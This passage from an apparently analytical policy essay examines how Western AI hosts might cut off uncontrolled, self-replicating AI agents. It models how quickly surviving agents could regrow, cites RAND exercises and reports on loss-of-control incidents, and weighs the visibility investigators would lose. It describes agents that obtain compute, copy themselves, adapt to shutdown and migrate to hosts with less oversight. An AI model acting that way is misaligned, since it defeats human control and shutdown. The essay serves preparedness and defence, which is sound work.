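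In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give a related reason to act early. They warn that containment may not work if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects them, and they recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible measures in advance. For hosts, this would mean agreeing beforehand on who can call for a cutoff and what evidence they need.

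The delay also depends on how quickly the surviving agents can multiply. A population that doubles at a steady rate returns to its old size in its doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/survival). Spam fell by two thirds after McColo was disconnected and recovered in about four months, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half months. If agents recovered at that pace, the delay would be about seven months at 15 per cent survival, almost four months at 35 per cent, and two weeks at 87 per cent. If they doubled every week, it would be 11 days at 35 per cent survival and less than two days at 87 per cent.

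These figures are based on the assumption that the survivors can find enough money and computing power to grow. Barnett, citing METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, says that future systems might be able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Agents that rent an open-weight model can grow more easily, as long as they can pay, because they don't need to copy the model.

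A Western cutoff would also leave fewer companies to deal with. Of the 87 hosts in OpenRouter's September directory, 37 would remain, including 23 with no listed country. Beijing could influence most of the other 14, so American officials could concentrate on one government. They would find it easier to ask Beijing for help once American companies had given up the agents' business.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that tested how American officials might approach such a crisis. A total of 50 participants, including current and former officials, advised the president after a huge cyberattack. They learned only in the second half of each exercise that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants said that an effective response to such agents would need rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, whereas they would have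 prepared for a military confrontation if China had been the attacker.

The scenario favoured cooperation because the agents had already spread around the world. But participants also wanted some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A cutoff by American hosts would have the same advantage, since officials could begin it before they knew whether the agents had an owner, and they could still call Beijing.

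### What investigators could no longer see

The case against a partial cutoff is that it may push the agents towards hosts that share less information. More generally, Gomes (2026) expects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move to informal channels and foreign providers with little oversight. The restriction would then make the activity harder to see without making it much safer.

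Gomes supports this with evidence of chip smuggling, the spread of programs for running models at home, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not what share of use moved or whether anyone had been watching it before. Agents also differ from the customers Gomes has in mind, most of whom would accept a supervised service if it were cheap and convenient. Gomes concedes that people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave.

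The survival formula can also be used to estimate how much information Western authorities would lose. Before the cutoff, a share of 1 − c of the agents' tokens comes from hosts that these authorities can't compel to hand over records. Afterwards, all of the remaining tokens come from such hosts. If c is 0.65 and displacement, d, is 0.8, total use falls by 13 per cent, but use beyond the authorities' reach rises from 35 to 87 per cent of the original total. If d is 0.2, use beyond their reach rises only to 48 per cent, and total use falls by more than half.

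How much investigators would lose from an immediate cutoff depends on what they were learning from the Western hosts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains that tracing an agent to its account requires a host that keeps logs and cooperates. If American hosts had such logs, closing the accounts at once could cut off the best source of information about the agents' servers, payments and foreign accounts. Investigators would lose little if the hosts had kept no useful records.

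Hosts could also slow the agents down before cutting them off. Ansari notes that Anthropic's policy provides for restricting a customer's speed, then suspending the account, and finally terminating it. An agent might mistake a modest slowdown for the ordinary variation between hosts and stay where investigators could watch it. A severe slowdown would probably drive it away, just as a refusal would. Investigators could use the extra days to trace the agents' other accounts and prepare requests to the hosts abroad, but the agents could keep doing damage in the meantime, and few officials would accept that delay if the agents were breaking into hospitals.
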